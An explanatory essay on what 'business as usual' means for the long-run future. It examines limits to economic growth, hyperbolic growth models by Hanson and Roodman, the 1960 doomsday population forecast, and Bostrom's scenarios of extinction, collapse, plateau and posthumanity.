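# Business-as-usual scenarios for the long-run future, and why some forecasters exclude them

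## What does "business as usual" mean for the long-run future?

A business-as-usual scenario describes a future in which present institutions and trends continue without a major break. Planners use such scenarios as a baseline for comparing other futures. Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) observe in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* that studies in demography, economics and sustainability science mostly look a few decades ahead and often extend existing trends. Some writers exclude business as usual from the futures they take seriously. People use the phrase for different things, so whether these writers are right depends on what they exclude.

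In climate research, a business-as-usual scenario assumes no policies beyond those already in place, and social and economic development in line with recent trends. This definition comes from the glossary in *Annex I* (2022) of the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science. The climate still changes in such a scenario. *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC* (2024) recounts that the panel's first report, in 1990, compared one business-as-usual scenario, with relatively high emissions, with three in which policy reduced emissions. According to the IPCC glossary, researchers now use the term less than they did.

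In writing about the far future, "business as usual" is usually about economic growth. In his 2021 essay *This Can't Go On*, Holden Karnofsky calls the world that living people remember, in which the economy grows by a few percent a year, the "Business As Usual world". This world is always changing, but at a pace people can keep up with. He writes that daily life in 2019 was much like 2018, noticeably different from 2010 and hugely different from 1980.

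### State, rate and trend

Baum and colleagues point out that continuity could mean that the state of civilisation stays the same, that it keeps changing at the same rate, or that the rate itself keeps changing in the same way. If X is some measure of civilisation, such as its population or output, these senses correspond to X, its first derivative with respect to time and its second derivative. World population has shown continuity only in the third sense, since it rises every year but its growth keeps slowing.

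Constant growth changes output even more. At 2% a year, output grows to about 7 times its starting level in a century (1.02^100 ≈ 7.2), and at 3% it grows to about 19 times. The world therefore changes greatly even if the growth rate doesn't, and a single percentage point makes a large difference to the result. By steady growth, economists mean a steady percentage. If output instead rose by the same amount each year, equal to 2% of today's total, it would only triple in a century.

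The table shows how far the three senses diverge. The paths are illustrations, not projections.

| What stays the same | Path of world output | Multiple of today's output after 100 years | After 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | No growth | 1 | 1 |
| Rate | 2% a year | 7 | 52 |
| Rate | 3% a year | 19 | 369 |
| Trend in the rate | 3% at first, falling by 0.02 percentage points each year | 7 | 7 |

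Steady growth of 2% a year and growth that falls gradually from 3% to 1% lead to almost the same output after one century, and someone living then could just as reasonably call either path business as usual. If growth on the second path keeps falling at the same pace, the two diverge widely over the next century. By the end of it, output on the steady path is 52 times today's level, while output on the other has peaked at a little above 9 times and fallen back to about 7.

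The same ambiguity applies to a plateau, in which technology and wealth level off permanently at or above where they are today. A plateau preserves the state of the world but ends the growth that people now think of as normal. So a writer who predicts a plateau may be affirming or denying business as usual, depending on which trend the writer holds constant.

Baum and colleagues use the term "status quo trajectory" for a path on which civilisation stays broadly recognisable to present observers into the distant future, with no radical change in its state or underlying trends. They admit that the boundary is fuzzy. The category covers a range of paths. For example, in 2017 the United Nations projected with 95% probability that world population in 2100 would be between roughly 9.5 and 13.5 billion, and both ends of that range would count as status quo. A harder problem is that some predictions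 of radical change come from extending present trends. Continued depletion of natural resources would eventually cause a catastrophe, and continued improvement in computer hardware would, according to some authors, lead to radical technological change.

### What would count as a break

Much of the recent argument concerns one possible break, transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution, or larger. Because this definition depends on AI's effect on the world, a system could meet it without being conscious or having many human abilities. Karnofsky also gave a more detailed definition, with several ways to qualify. AI would qualify if it did, unaided, all the work of human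 scientists in developing another technology that then transformed the world. It would also qualify if it performed, at roughly the cost of human workers, the tasks that in 2016 accounted for most full-time jobs or over half of world wages. Another way to qualify would be for a technology built around AI, such as surveillance or autonomous weapons, to drive the transition itself.

Readers tend to underestimate the size of the change that "transformative AI" refers to. Muehlhauser (2019), in *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, suspected that talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" had misled them, since that phrase usually means a far more modest change. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed much more after the industrial revolution than during the Black Death or the two world wars.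 He added that developments may settle the outcome long before the effects arrive. By 1810, he suggests, the eventual impact of the industrial revolution may have been all but certain, though most of it still lay ahead. This matters for any test of continuity, because growth statistics could likewise look ordinary for some years after transformative AI had become inevitable.

Explosive growth is a narrower idea than transformative AI and easier to measure. In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky uses a threshold of more than 30% annual growth in the world economy. At 2% a year, output doubles in about 35 years. At 30%, it doubles in under three years and grows as much in less than eight years as it would in a century at 2%. Even at a lower threshold of 15%, output would double about every five years. Transformative AI might cause explosive growth, but the definitions allow one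 without the other. For example, a surveillance technology could transform political life and add little to output.

### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a probability attached or implied. The United Nations population range is a forecast, so a population of 8 billion in 2100 would count against it. A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could go. The IPCC glossary defines scenarios as plausible descriptions based on consistent assumptions about driving forces, such as prices or the rate of technological change, and specifies that they are neither predictions nor forecasts. If events turn out differently, that alone does not refute the scenario.

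A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. In 2016, for example, Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. He was fairly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more.

Planners often prefer scenarios because they believe that they face deep uncertainty. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, a study from the research institute RAND, use this term where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

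- the conceptual models that describe how the main driving forces interact
- the probability distributions for the key variables in those models
- how to value the alternative outcomes

Under this definition, deep uncertainty can come from disagreement as well as ignorance. Two ministries are together in deep uncertainty if each is quite sure of its own model and neither can persuade the other. The IPCC has since adopted the definition almost word for word.

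The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set of scenarios for policymakers published in June 2026, defines deep uncertainty as a condition "where outcomes and even the range of possibilities are unknown", and which neither more data nor calculating probabilities can resolve. This definition omits disputes about values, but it makes explicit what the RAND wording only implies, that the list of possible outcomes may be incomplete.

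People dispute whether anyone should assign probabilities under such conditions. The team that wrote the IPCC's emissions scenarios of 2000 faced pressure to assign probabilities to them, or at least to name the most likely one. According to *The use of decision making under deep uncertainty in the IPCC*, the team refused because it thought numbers would mislead, since the uncertainties were intrinsic and social and technological systems are reflexive, meaning that they respond to what people expect of them. Karnofsky called very high uncertainty the only defensible position on when transformative AI would arrive, but still gave a number. A planner who declines to assign probabilities may leave business as usual out of a set of scenarios, but cannot consistently call it improbable.

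### Default or one possibility among several

Continuity is the general claim that no major break occurs within a stated period. Forecasters can treat it as the default, which holds until evidence overturns it, or as one possibility among several, whose probability must be justified like the rest.

Karnofsky describes the reasoning behind a default when he tries to formalise the reaction that a forecast is "too wild". If someone claims that college will be obsolete in ten years, a listener may find no flaw in the argument and still doubt it, because college has been anything but obsolete for hundreds of years. The listener takes a starting probability from that record, and the speaker then has the burden of explaining why the coming decade differs from all the earlier ones. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable first response to forecasts of transformative AI, but argues that the burden is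 lighter than it seems.

How much the starting point matters is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose one forecaster treats continuity over the next century as the default and gives it 95%. Another draws up a list of four futures (growth continues, growth stops, growth explodes, civilisation collapses) and gives each of them 25%. Both then learn something that is five times as likely if any of the breaks is coming as it is if growth continues. By Bayes' theorem, each multiplies the odds on continuity by one fifth:

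- Default: odds of 19 to 1 become 19 to 5, and the credence in continuity falls from 95% to 79%.
- List: odds of 1 to 3 become 1 to 15, and the credence falls from 25% to about 6%.

The two agree about the evidence and how to reason from it, yet one still expects continuity and the other now considers it very unlikely. Both starting points need justification: starting at 95% requires a record of past continuity that is relevant to the coming century, and starting with equal quarters requires a reason for dividing the future into those four scenarios. People can also plan around a default for years without estimating its probability, whereas a scenario on a list has to be given one once someone asks for the numbers.

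### Three kinds of exclusion

When a writer excludes business as usual, the simplest interpretation is that they think it is improbable. Baum and colleagues, for example, conclude that status quo trajectories are "rather unlikely" to persist over the long term. This is a claim about the world, so evidence that civilisation is sturdier than they suppose would count against it.

Scenario planners can leave business as usual out of a set without judging how likely it is. The Government Office for Science designed its five futures to stretch policymakers' assumptions and did not set out to estimate their likelihood. AI advances in all five, although the mildest, in which progress slows and the economic gains are minimal, comes close to business as usual if the trend in question is economic growth. An uneventful 2030 would not show that the omission was a mistake, because the planners wanted scenarios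 that would expose weak policies.

A decision-maker may also disregard continuity because the decision does not depend on it. In 2016 Karnofsky gave transformative AI at least a 10% chance of being developed within 20 years, and treated this as an important reason to make the risks of advanced AI a major priority for Open Philanthropy. The chance that it would not be developed in that time could have been as high as 90%, but he set that more probable future aside because the case for the work depended on transformative AI arriving.

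A little algebra shows when this is legitimate. Let p be the probability of continuity, and compare two actions, A and B. The expected advantage of A over B is

p × (advantage of A if things continue) + (1 − p) × (advantage of A if there is a break).

If A and B do equally well under continuity, the first term is zero, and for any p below 1 the sign of the sum depends only on what happens in a break. In practice, the first term is seldom exactly zero. For example, money spent on AI risk could also have done some good in an uneventful world.

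### Over what period?

Each of these claims means little without a time horizon. The UK scenarios run to 2030, Karnofsky's 2016 credence covered 20 years, and Baum and co-authors consider civilisation in a million, a billion and even a trillion years. A person could accept all three positions and still expect next year to resemble this one.

The chance that business as usual continues depends on the period considered. A hazard rate is the chance that a state of affairs ends in a given year, if it has lasted until then. If we assume, for simplicity, a constant hazard rate of one in a thousand, business as usual has a 99% chance of lasting ten years, a 90% chance of lasting a century, and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting ten thousand years. Two people who call continuity nearly certain and nearly impossible over different periods may therefore agree on the yearly risk.

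The effect of growth depends just as much on the period. At 2% a year, output rises by about 22% in ten years and reaches about 7 times its starting level in a century. Over ten thousand years, the same rate would multiply it by about 10^86.

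## Can economic growth continue at today's rate?

If the economy grew 2% a year for ten thousand years, it would become far too large for the matter within reach to support. This is the central argument of Karnofsky's *This Can't Go On*. He bases the 2% rate on recent US growth. The world economy has grown faster, partly because poorer countries are catching up, and a faster rate would strengthen his argument.

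After 8,200 years of 2% growth, the economy would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size. Karnofsky estimates that our galaxy contains 5.4 × 10^69 atoms, dividing a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass by the mass of a hydrogen atom, the lightest kind. The galaxy extends well over 100,000 light years, so nobody could leave it in 8,200 years. Each atom would therefore have to support about six economies the size of today's world economy.

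The result barely depends on the estimate of the number of atoms. If the economy can grow at most M-fold, growth at a yearly rate g must end within ln M / ln(1 + g) years. Because this limit depends on the logarithm of M, making M a billion times larger would add only about 1,050 years at 2% growth. The growth rate matters far more. If M is 10^70, growth could last about 5,500 years at 3%, 16,000 at 1%, and 160,000 at 0.1%.

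Karnofsky adapted the argument from *Limits To Growth*, a September 2009 post by Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Hanson assumed that the economy doubles every 15 years, roughly the world rate at the time. At that rate, it would grow 10^200-fold in ten thousand years. Each atom in the galaxy would then have to support 10^140 people at today's standard of living, or one person living 10^140 times better. Slower growth only postpones the problem, since an economy that doubled once a century would be 10^3010 times as large after a million years.

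### The same argument with energy

Karnofsky also cites a calculation about energy, in which growth reaches its limits sooner, from *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011), a post on the physicist Tom Murphy's blog Do the Math. Energy use in the United States has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. Murphy assumes 2.3%, which simplifies the arithmetic because energy use then rises tenfold every century. Solar panels of 20% efficiency covering all the Earth's land would yield about 600 times what the world used in 2011, and energy use growing at 2.3% would reach that level in about 280 years. Murphy calculates that growth could continue for 1,350 years with perfect panels surrounding the Sun, and for about 2,500 years with the output of every star in the galaxy.

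Fusion or some undiscovered energy source would not remove the limit, because nearly all the energy that people use ends up as heat. In *Limits to economic growth* (*Nature Physics*, 2022), Murphy adds this heat to the sunlight that the Earth absorbs and calculates how hot the planet would have to be to radiate the total back to space. Waste heat is now about one ten-thousandth of the absorbed sunlight. If energy use kept growing tenfold each century, the two would be equal in four centuries, and the Earth's surface would reach the boiling point of water soon afterwards.

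Murphy points out that growth in energy use has already been slowing for some 50 years, and he expects it to stop long before waste heat becomes a serious concern. The economist Noah Smith, replying to him on Noahpinion, accepted the basic argument. Economic output, however, has been growing faster than energy use. By Murphy's figures, energy use rises by about 2% a year and the energy needed for each dollar of output falls by about 1%, so the economy grows by about 3%.

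### Growth without matter

The main objection to this argument is that economic value can grow without a proportional increase in the use of matter or energy. A better film does not need more atoms than a worse one. Hanson's arithmetic was a reply to this objection. He had remarked that growth could not continue at familiar rates for another ten thousand years, and his colleague Bryan Caplan answered on Econlib (2009) that "Economics is about value, not matter". Caplan asked why growth of 1%, or even 10%, couldn't continue forever inside simulations if people accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes for real ones.

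Hanson responded by asking how good life would have to be for growth to continue at today's rate. Imagine someone living at subsistence, whose satisfaction rises with the square root of income. They can either move to today's world average, about 20 times subsistence, or roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive 10^140 times subsistence if every die comes up 1 and nothing otherwise. They should choose the dice, because the expected satisfaction is 10 (a 1 in 10^69 chance of 10^70), compared with about 4.5 for the certain move. Hanson doubted that any experience could be worth such a gamble to creatures like us.

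In a second post on Econlib, Caplan imagined a universe containing only one person and a virtual reality machine in which whatever this person thinks happens. He asked why that standard of living should not be called infinitely higher than ours. Hanson replied with the same test. If it were infinitely more valuable, people would give up half of a normal income for an arbitrarily small chance of it, and he did not believe anyone would.

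In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, a follow-up to his essay, Karnofsky concedes that an economy of that size is conceivable. Suppose people discovered an experience that the market valued at $10^85, or 10^71 times what the world now produces in a year. If one person had it, the economy would be that large, using only the 10^28 or so atoms of a human body. But someone who valued the experience that highly, and was neutral about risk, would accept almost certain death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of it. If one person for every atom in the galaxy took the gamble, they would probably all die.

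Karnofsky also estimates the limit by imagining an extremely valuable world and calculating when growth would reach it. He supposes that the best second of a person's life is worth as much as the whole world's annual output, which is surely too generous, and that every atom in the galaxy is a person living a year made entirely of such seconds. He calculates that growth of 2% would reach this level of value in 9,150 years. He counts ten times too many seconds in a year, but correcting this only shortens the time to about 9,000 years. If growth continued at 2% for another 1,200 years, each of those lives would have to become some 20 billion times better still.

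A stronger version of the objection than Caplan's is that value may depend on how atoms are arranged, and the number of possible arrangements is vastly greater than the number of atoms. Just 300 atoms with two possible states each can be arranged in more ways than there are atoms in the galaxy. But having more arrangements to choose from does not make the best of them proportionately more valuable. Karnofsky instead replies that if people learned which arrangements of matter produce the most value, he would expect them to use that knowledge quickly and come close to the limit. He sees no reason why they would get there at a steady 2% a year over thousands of years. He presents this as a judgement of plausibility and says he has not proved steady growth impossible.

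Murphy also makes an economic argument in reply, under which growth would end much sooner. He imagines that physical resource use stops growing when half of the economy depends on it, while the other half keeps total growth at 2.3% a year. The physical half would shrink to 5% of the economy after one century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials would be nearly free, yet nobody could live without them. Murphy thinks this is absurd because one rich person could buy the entire supply and raise the price. He concludes that the physical share must eventually stop falling, and that growth then stops too.

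This last step is doubtful. Suppose physical goods settle at a quarter of all spending, while the quantity of other goods keeps rising by 2.3% a year and their relative price falls just as fast. Spending shares would stay fixed, but statisticians who weight each sector's growth by its share would still record growth of about 1.7% a year. Murphy's conclusion follows if we measure the economy by how much food or energy its output could buy, but not if we use the usual measure of real output. His claim that growth would end within about a century of the physical limit is therefore much weaker than his claim about energy.

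### What the limit leaves open

The arithmetic implies only that growth at today's percentage rate must end within some thousands of years, unless value can rise almost without bound in a fixed amount of matter. Growth at this rate could end next year or in the year 9000. If 2% growth were equally likely to end in any of the 82 centuries that Karnofsky's calculation allows, the chance of it ending in this century would be a little over 1%.

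Some of his readers reacted this way, saying in effect that the limit wouldn't matter for a few thousand years. In his response, *Why talk about 10,000 years from now?*, Karnofsky defends the long view on the grounds that far more people will live in the distant future than are alive now, and that taking this perspective makes people less quick to dismiss strange possibilities. He doesn't argue that the limit is any closer. To argue that growth may change much sooner, he turns to evidence from the past.

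### Two charts of the same history

Karnofsky uses the same data to draw two charts of world output, one starting in 1950 and the other in 5000 BC. Both have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which growth at a constant percentage rate is a straight line. The line since 1950 is almost straight, and extending it seems natural. The line since 5000 BC barely rises for thousands of years, then steepens until it is nearly vertical in the last stretch, which includes the whole period covered by the first chart.

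*Hyperbolic growth*, a blog post that uses estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong, lists successive doubling times from the year 0, which illustrate the same point.

| Doubling of world output completed by | Years it took |
|---|---|
| 1000 | 1,000 |
| 1570 | 600 |
| 1765 | 200 |
| 1860 | 100 |
| 1900 | 40 |
| 1940 | 40 |
| 1960 | 20 |
| 1975 | 15 |
| 1995 | 20 |

The doubling after that took more than 20 years. The last few rows show fairly steady growth with some slowing, while the full table shows growth accelerating for most of two thousand years before the acceleration stopped. Neither starting date is wrong, but a forecaster who starts in 1950 takes the base rate from a period when growth was unusually fast and stable. The longer record also raises the question of whether growth accelerated smoothly or in a few jumps.

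### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, argued that economic growth speeds up in jumps. He modelled two million years of world output as a combination of exponential processes, each with a fixed doubling time. A new process starts out too small to notice, grows faster than the existing ones, and eventually dominates total output. The table gives the estimates for his preferred version of the model, from a May 2000 draft.

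| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Each mode grew over a hundred times faster than the one before it. The date for industry looks odd because industry and farming complement each other in this version, so the transition is slow, and the world was still in the middle of it in 2000. Hanson matched the data with an average error of 1.7% using only three modes. The best smoothly accelerating curve had an error of 10%, and it reached infinity in 2004.

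Hanson then estimated that if another transition shortened the doubling time by as large a factor as the earlier ones did, the economy would double every one to two weeks. The timing is much less certain. Assuming a similar amount of growth in each mode, he obtained dates of 1976, 1996 and 2072, two of which had already passed when he wrote. Another way of counting gave 2067, 2075 and 2120. In the final version of the paper, Hanson says that all this only weakly suggests a new mode within a century, and the caution is right, because he was extrapolating from at most three earlier transitions.

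His preferred model has also done poorly since. If the world had been completing a slow transition to a doubling time of 6.3 years, growth should have kept rising after 2000, but world output took until 2019 to double. An alternative version in the same draft, a sum of four exponentials, gives industry a doubling time of 15 years, which is closer to what happened. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it also implies that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold growth. But its second-to-last mode, with a doubling time of 58 years, doesn't correspond to anything in particular, and Hanson thought it mainly smoothed the curve.

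### Roodman's fitted model

David Roodman approached the same history with a single equation in Open Philanthropy's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020). Without its random element, and in its simplest form, the equation is

dY/dt = a × Y^(1 + b)

Here Y is world output, t is time, and a and b are constants estimated from the data. Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, a × Y^b. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is positive, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which more output supports more people, who have more ideas, which raise output.

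Any positive b makes output infinite at a finite date. The solution of the equation is

Y = C / (T − t)^(1/b)

where C is a constant and T is the date at which the denominator reaches zero. The output levels that Roodman gives along his fitted line imply that b is about 0.56. Each doubling of output then raises the growth rate by nearly half, so the next doubling takes only about 68% as long. If one doubling takes 100 years, the next takes 68, the one after that 46, and so on. However many doublings follow, they all fit within about 310 years. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports a similar range, with b between 0.5 and 0.75.

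Roodman modeled output using data from 10,000 BC to 2019, adding randomness to represent chance events such as plagues and lucky inventions. In one simulation that starts in 10,000 BC, output explodes before 3000 BC, while in others it has not exploded by AD 5000. When he ran the simulations forward from 2019, the median date for infinite output was 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance in the model that output would never explode was only about 1 in 10^69.

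Output cannot be infinite. Roodman calls it a paradox that a good description of the past leads to an impossible future, and says that adding randomness did not remove the paradox. He concludes that a system whose growth rate rises with its size is unstable, and may implode as well as explode. Karnofsky reads infinity as a sign that growth would be as fast as possible until it reached some physical limit.

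Roodman also tested the model by fitting it to the data before a given date and comparing its predictions with the next observation. Output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths, and the figures for 1870 and 1913 were also above the 90th percentile. So even the best smooth curve underpredicts growth during the industrial revolution. Since 1990 the model has erred in the other direction, with all four observations low in the simulated range. The fitted line implies growth of about 6.4% in 2019 and 8.5% in 2026, while output grew by an average of 3.7% a year from 2000 to 2019. The 2047 date therefore depends on output catching up with a path it has been falling behind for decades.

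### How far to trust the early data

Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, has criticised both the data behind such curves and the way people fit them. His criticism set off a long debate, which Karnofsky discusses in *A note on historical economic growth* on his blog, Cold Takes.

Nobody measured world output in 5000 BC, or even counted people. Most people lived close to subsistence until about 1800, so historians estimate output before then mainly from population. Roodman's series begins with 4 million people multiplied by $400 each. The population figures come largely from Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who acknowledged that their early estimates were hypothetical. Hanson discarded the three oldest population figures in his source because they were forty-year-old speculations by one author. A smooth curve fitted to these estimates may partly reflect how scholars filled the gaps.

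Garfinkel's objection to the fitting would stand even if the data were sound. Growth in the last two or three centuries has been so much faster than anything earlier that a curve can match the whole record well by rising steeply at the end. A good match therefore does not show that growth was already accelerating in the thousands of years before, as the feedback loop requires. Slow, irregular growth followed by a single jump at the industrial revolution could produce much the same record.

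The extrapolated date also changes with the period the curve starts from. According to AI Impacts, extrapolating from growth between AD 0 and 500 gives infinite growth sometime between 1700 and 2000. The period from 500 to 1000 gives a date of about 2100, and the period from 1300 to 1950 gives the later twentieth century. Most of these dates have passed without growth becoming infinite, though they arguably agree well for such poor data.

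If Garfinkel is right, the case for smooth acceleration weakens and Hanson's picture of separate growth modes becomes more plausible. Karnofsky thinks his own conclusions would mostly survive, because a world that has changed modes twice could do so again, but he admits that the argument would be weaker. Forecasters could also no longer get a date by extending a smooth curve, and two past jumps give them little basis for predicting when the next will come.

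### The prediction for 13 November 2026

One extrapolation of accelerating growth is old enough to check against later data. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" in *Science*. They fitted a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, to world population since the birth of Jesus. The curve matched well, and they calculated the year in the title by extending it, though they chose a Friday the 13th as a joke.

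As of early October 2026, the predicted date is five weeks away. A simple hyperbola that starts from 3 billion people in 1960 and reaches infinity on that date would put world population at about 2 trillion by now, but the actual figure is a little over 8 billion. The trend broke soon after the paper appeared. Population growth peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had halved by 2020.

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019), an essay by Scott Alexander that draws on ideas from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, explains why growth stopped accelerating. For most of history, better farming or tools meant that the land could feed more people, and more children survived until living standards fell back to near subsistence. The larger population then produced more inventions, and the cycle ran a little faster each time. In the twentieth century, couples began to have fewer children than they could feed.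 Output kept growing, but population no longer rose with it as it had before, so growth in the number of potential inventors stopped accelerating. The growth rate of output levelled off at about the same time.

The curve would soon have failed even without this change. Alexander suggests that population can at most double each generation, which is about 3% a year. From the early 1990s onwards, a hyperbola ending in 2026 requires faster growth than that.

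The population extrapolation fit two thousand years of data well, yet it became inaccurate within ten years. That is a serious reason to doubt Roodman's curve, which fits twelve thousand years of data well but has also been too high since 1990. But the failure doesn't support assuming constant growth instead. Someone who assumed in 1968 that population would keep growing at 2.1% a year would have predicted nearly 12 billion people for 2026, which is also far too many.

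The slowdown does not show that acceleration is over for good, because only one link in the feedback loop failed, when higher output stopped leading to more people. Alexander points out that tractors replaced farm workers but could not invent anything. If AI could do research, money would again buy more researchers, and hyperbolic growth could resume until something else held it back. Economists disagree about how soon that would happen. Roodman adds that earlier slowdowns ended in bursts of innovation, though he does not claim that this one will. Whether growth accelerates again depends on whether something restores the failed link, and fitting a curve to past growth cannot tell us that.

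### Stagnation, explosion or collapse

If growth can't stay at a few percent a year forever, Karnofsky sees three main alternatives. In stagnation, growth slows until the economy levels off near some maximum size. In an explosion, growth speeds up and reaches its limits sooner. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years, and one that doubled every month for at most 20. In a collapse, a catastrophe kills everyone or does so much damage that civilisation never regains today's rate of growth. He also allows for other outcomes, such as civilisation repeatedly falling and recovering. Because each decline would undo earlier gains, the periods of growth at today's rate could then total far more than 82 centuries.

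Stagnation fits this list less neatly than the other items, because growth could fade so slowly that nobody noticed a break. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017) describes such a path. By its figures, world growth peaked at about 5.9% in 1965 and had fallen to 3.5% by 2012, though output had doubled three times. The essay treats a permanent peak as a real possibility and models a decline that roughly mirrors the earlier rise, with growth of 1.8% in 2037, 1% in 2082, 0.5% in 2162 and 0.13% in 2992, about the rate of the tenth century. The model is hypothetical, and the essay does not call it the most likely outcome.

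Karnofsky would classify this path as stagnation, because his definition includes growth that slows gradually until it ends. That is reasonable if business as usual means growth of a few percent a year. On this path, such growth disappears well before the end of this century, along with much of what depends on it. Murphy lists interest rates, mortgages and pensions among the institutions that rest on the assumption of growth.

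But if business as usual means that the growth rate keeps declining slowly, the same path counts as business as usual for centuries. Nobody alive in 2037 would see growth fall by more than about one percentage point in the rest of their life, and output would still double between 2037 and 2082. By this standard, the world has been on such a path since the 1960s.

Karnofsky's arithmetic does not rule out this version of business as usual. On the decelerating path, output rises by about $3 trillion a year, in 1990 dollars, from the middle of this century. If it kept rising by that amount for ten thousand years, the economy would be only about 400 times as large as in 2012, and the galaxy has more than enough atoms to support an economy of that size.

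## Why do some writers think continuity is improbable in the far future?

Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that even if growth has to end, civilisation is also unlikely to settle near its present level and stay there. He was interested in growth mainly for how it affects the basic conditions of human life, such as how long people live and what they can do. Baum and colleagues reached a similar conclusion ten years later. Both arguments rely partly on visible signs of change and partly on the way small yearly risks add up over long periods.

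### Bostrom's four families of scenarios

Bostrom sorts humanity's possible futures into four families:

- Extinction: humanity dies out and leaves no successors.
- Recurrent collapse: civilisation falls and recovers over and over again.
- Plateau: technology levels off for good, either near today's level or moderately above it.
- Posthumanity: technology or economic development changes the human condition radically.

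He calls a condition posthuman if the population exceeds a trillion, life expectancy exceeds 500 years, or a large fraction of people have mental abilities well beyond the current human maximum. Near-complete control over what people see, hear and feel would also qualify, as would psychological suffering becoming rare, or any other change of similar size. He admits the definition is vague and arbitrary. It is also demanding, since a typical lifespan of 150 years would not be enough to meet it.

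Business as usual is a plateau only if it means that the world stays as it is. If it means steady growth, the world soon passes today's level and may well become posthuman.

Bostrom considers the risk of extinction over a period of about 100,000 years. He cites the philosopher John Leslie, who estimated a 30% chance that humanity will not survive the next five centuries. Bostrom himself had argued in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the chance of an existential disaster below 25%. Existential disasters include extinction and any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. He warns that scholars who think the threats are severe may be more likely to write books about them, which would make the published estimates more pessimistic than expert opinion as a whole.

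Nick Bostrom thinks recurrent collapse is unlikely because its cause would have to bring down every advanced civilisation, however well prepared, without ever killing everyone. He expects any such cycle to end eventually in extinction, a stable civilisation or a posthuman condition. Every collapse in the historical record was local, so there is no precedent for a global cycle.

### The case against stasis

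Bostrom calls it implausible that civilisation will stay near today's level. His first reason is the pace of recent change. He cites the historian of technology Vaclav Smil's judgement that the past six generations had seen the fastest and most profound change in 5,000 years of recorded history. If the Earth had formed a year ago, agriculture would have begun a little over a minute ago and the Industrial Revolution less than two seconds ago. It would be a strange coincidence if humanity had reached its final condition just now.

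This is good evidence that change has not recently stopped, but much weaker evidence against a gradual levelling off, because any plateau that follows rapid growth has rapid change shortly before it. On a logistic curve, the S-shaped path of a quantity approaching a ceiling, the yearly increase is largest when the quantity is at half its final level. People alive at that point would see record change even though the plateau was near. Smil also thought the 1880s were the most innovative decade in history, a view Bostrom cites later in the paper when he questions whether technological progress has sped up as much as some writers claim.

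Stasis would also break several long trends. Bostrom calculates that if the world economy keeps growing as it did in the previous half century, the world will be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100. Both figures imply growth of about 4% a year from 2000. Actual growth averaged 3.7% from 2000 to 2019, so the extrapolation has held up fairly well.

But this reason appeals to one kind of continuity, a growth trend, to argue against another, a plateau, so someone who defines business as usual as steady growth can accept it. The trend also is not evidence against a plateau in the very long run, because Karnofsky's arithmetic implies that the trend must end within some thousands of years.

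Bostrom's remaining reason is that people can already foresee technologies that would transform human life. He mentions virtual reality, surveillance, drugs that adjust personality and mood, cognitive enhancement, nanotechnology and machine intelligence. If medicine could keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about a thousand years, which is posthuman by his definition. He asks sceptics whether they think such technologies are impossible or just a long way off. Someone who is confident that nobody will control ageing within 50 years may be much less confident about 200 years, or 10,000. This is the best of his three reasons for the far future, since developing just one of these technologies might be enough to end continuity.

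### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom supports this reasoning with what he calls the Technological Completion Conjecture, the general claim that unless scientific and technological development effectively ceases, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He compares research to pouring sand into a large box. How people pour determines where the piles rise first, but if they keep pouring, the sand eventually fills the box. Similarly, funding decisions affect which capabilities arrive first, but general progress later makes the neglected ones so easy to develop that a tiny effort is enough.

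He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be consistent with the laws of physics but too difficult for anyone to develop, however long they tried. Or people might be able to develop some technology but never do so, even though research in general continues.

Even if the conjecture is true, a posthuman future does not necessarily follow. The conjecture applies only if research continues, and research might stop. People might also obtain a capability and not use it. For example, a society that knew how to extend life to 500 years could forbid the treatment.

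Bostrom therefore asks what could make technology level off moderately above today's level. He sees no sign that the laws of physics rule out a posthuman condition. It could be too difficult to reach, but a long series of hard steps would only delay it. Difficulty would prevent it permanently only if the necessary systems were so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Such barriers would also have to block every route, including biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI.

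Humanity might instead choose to stop developing new technology, but the aversion to it would have to take hold in every country, leave no underground movement able to continue the research, and last for tens of thousands of years. It would also have to spread and persist without tools such as mind control or total surveillance, which might themselves change human life enough to count as posthuman.

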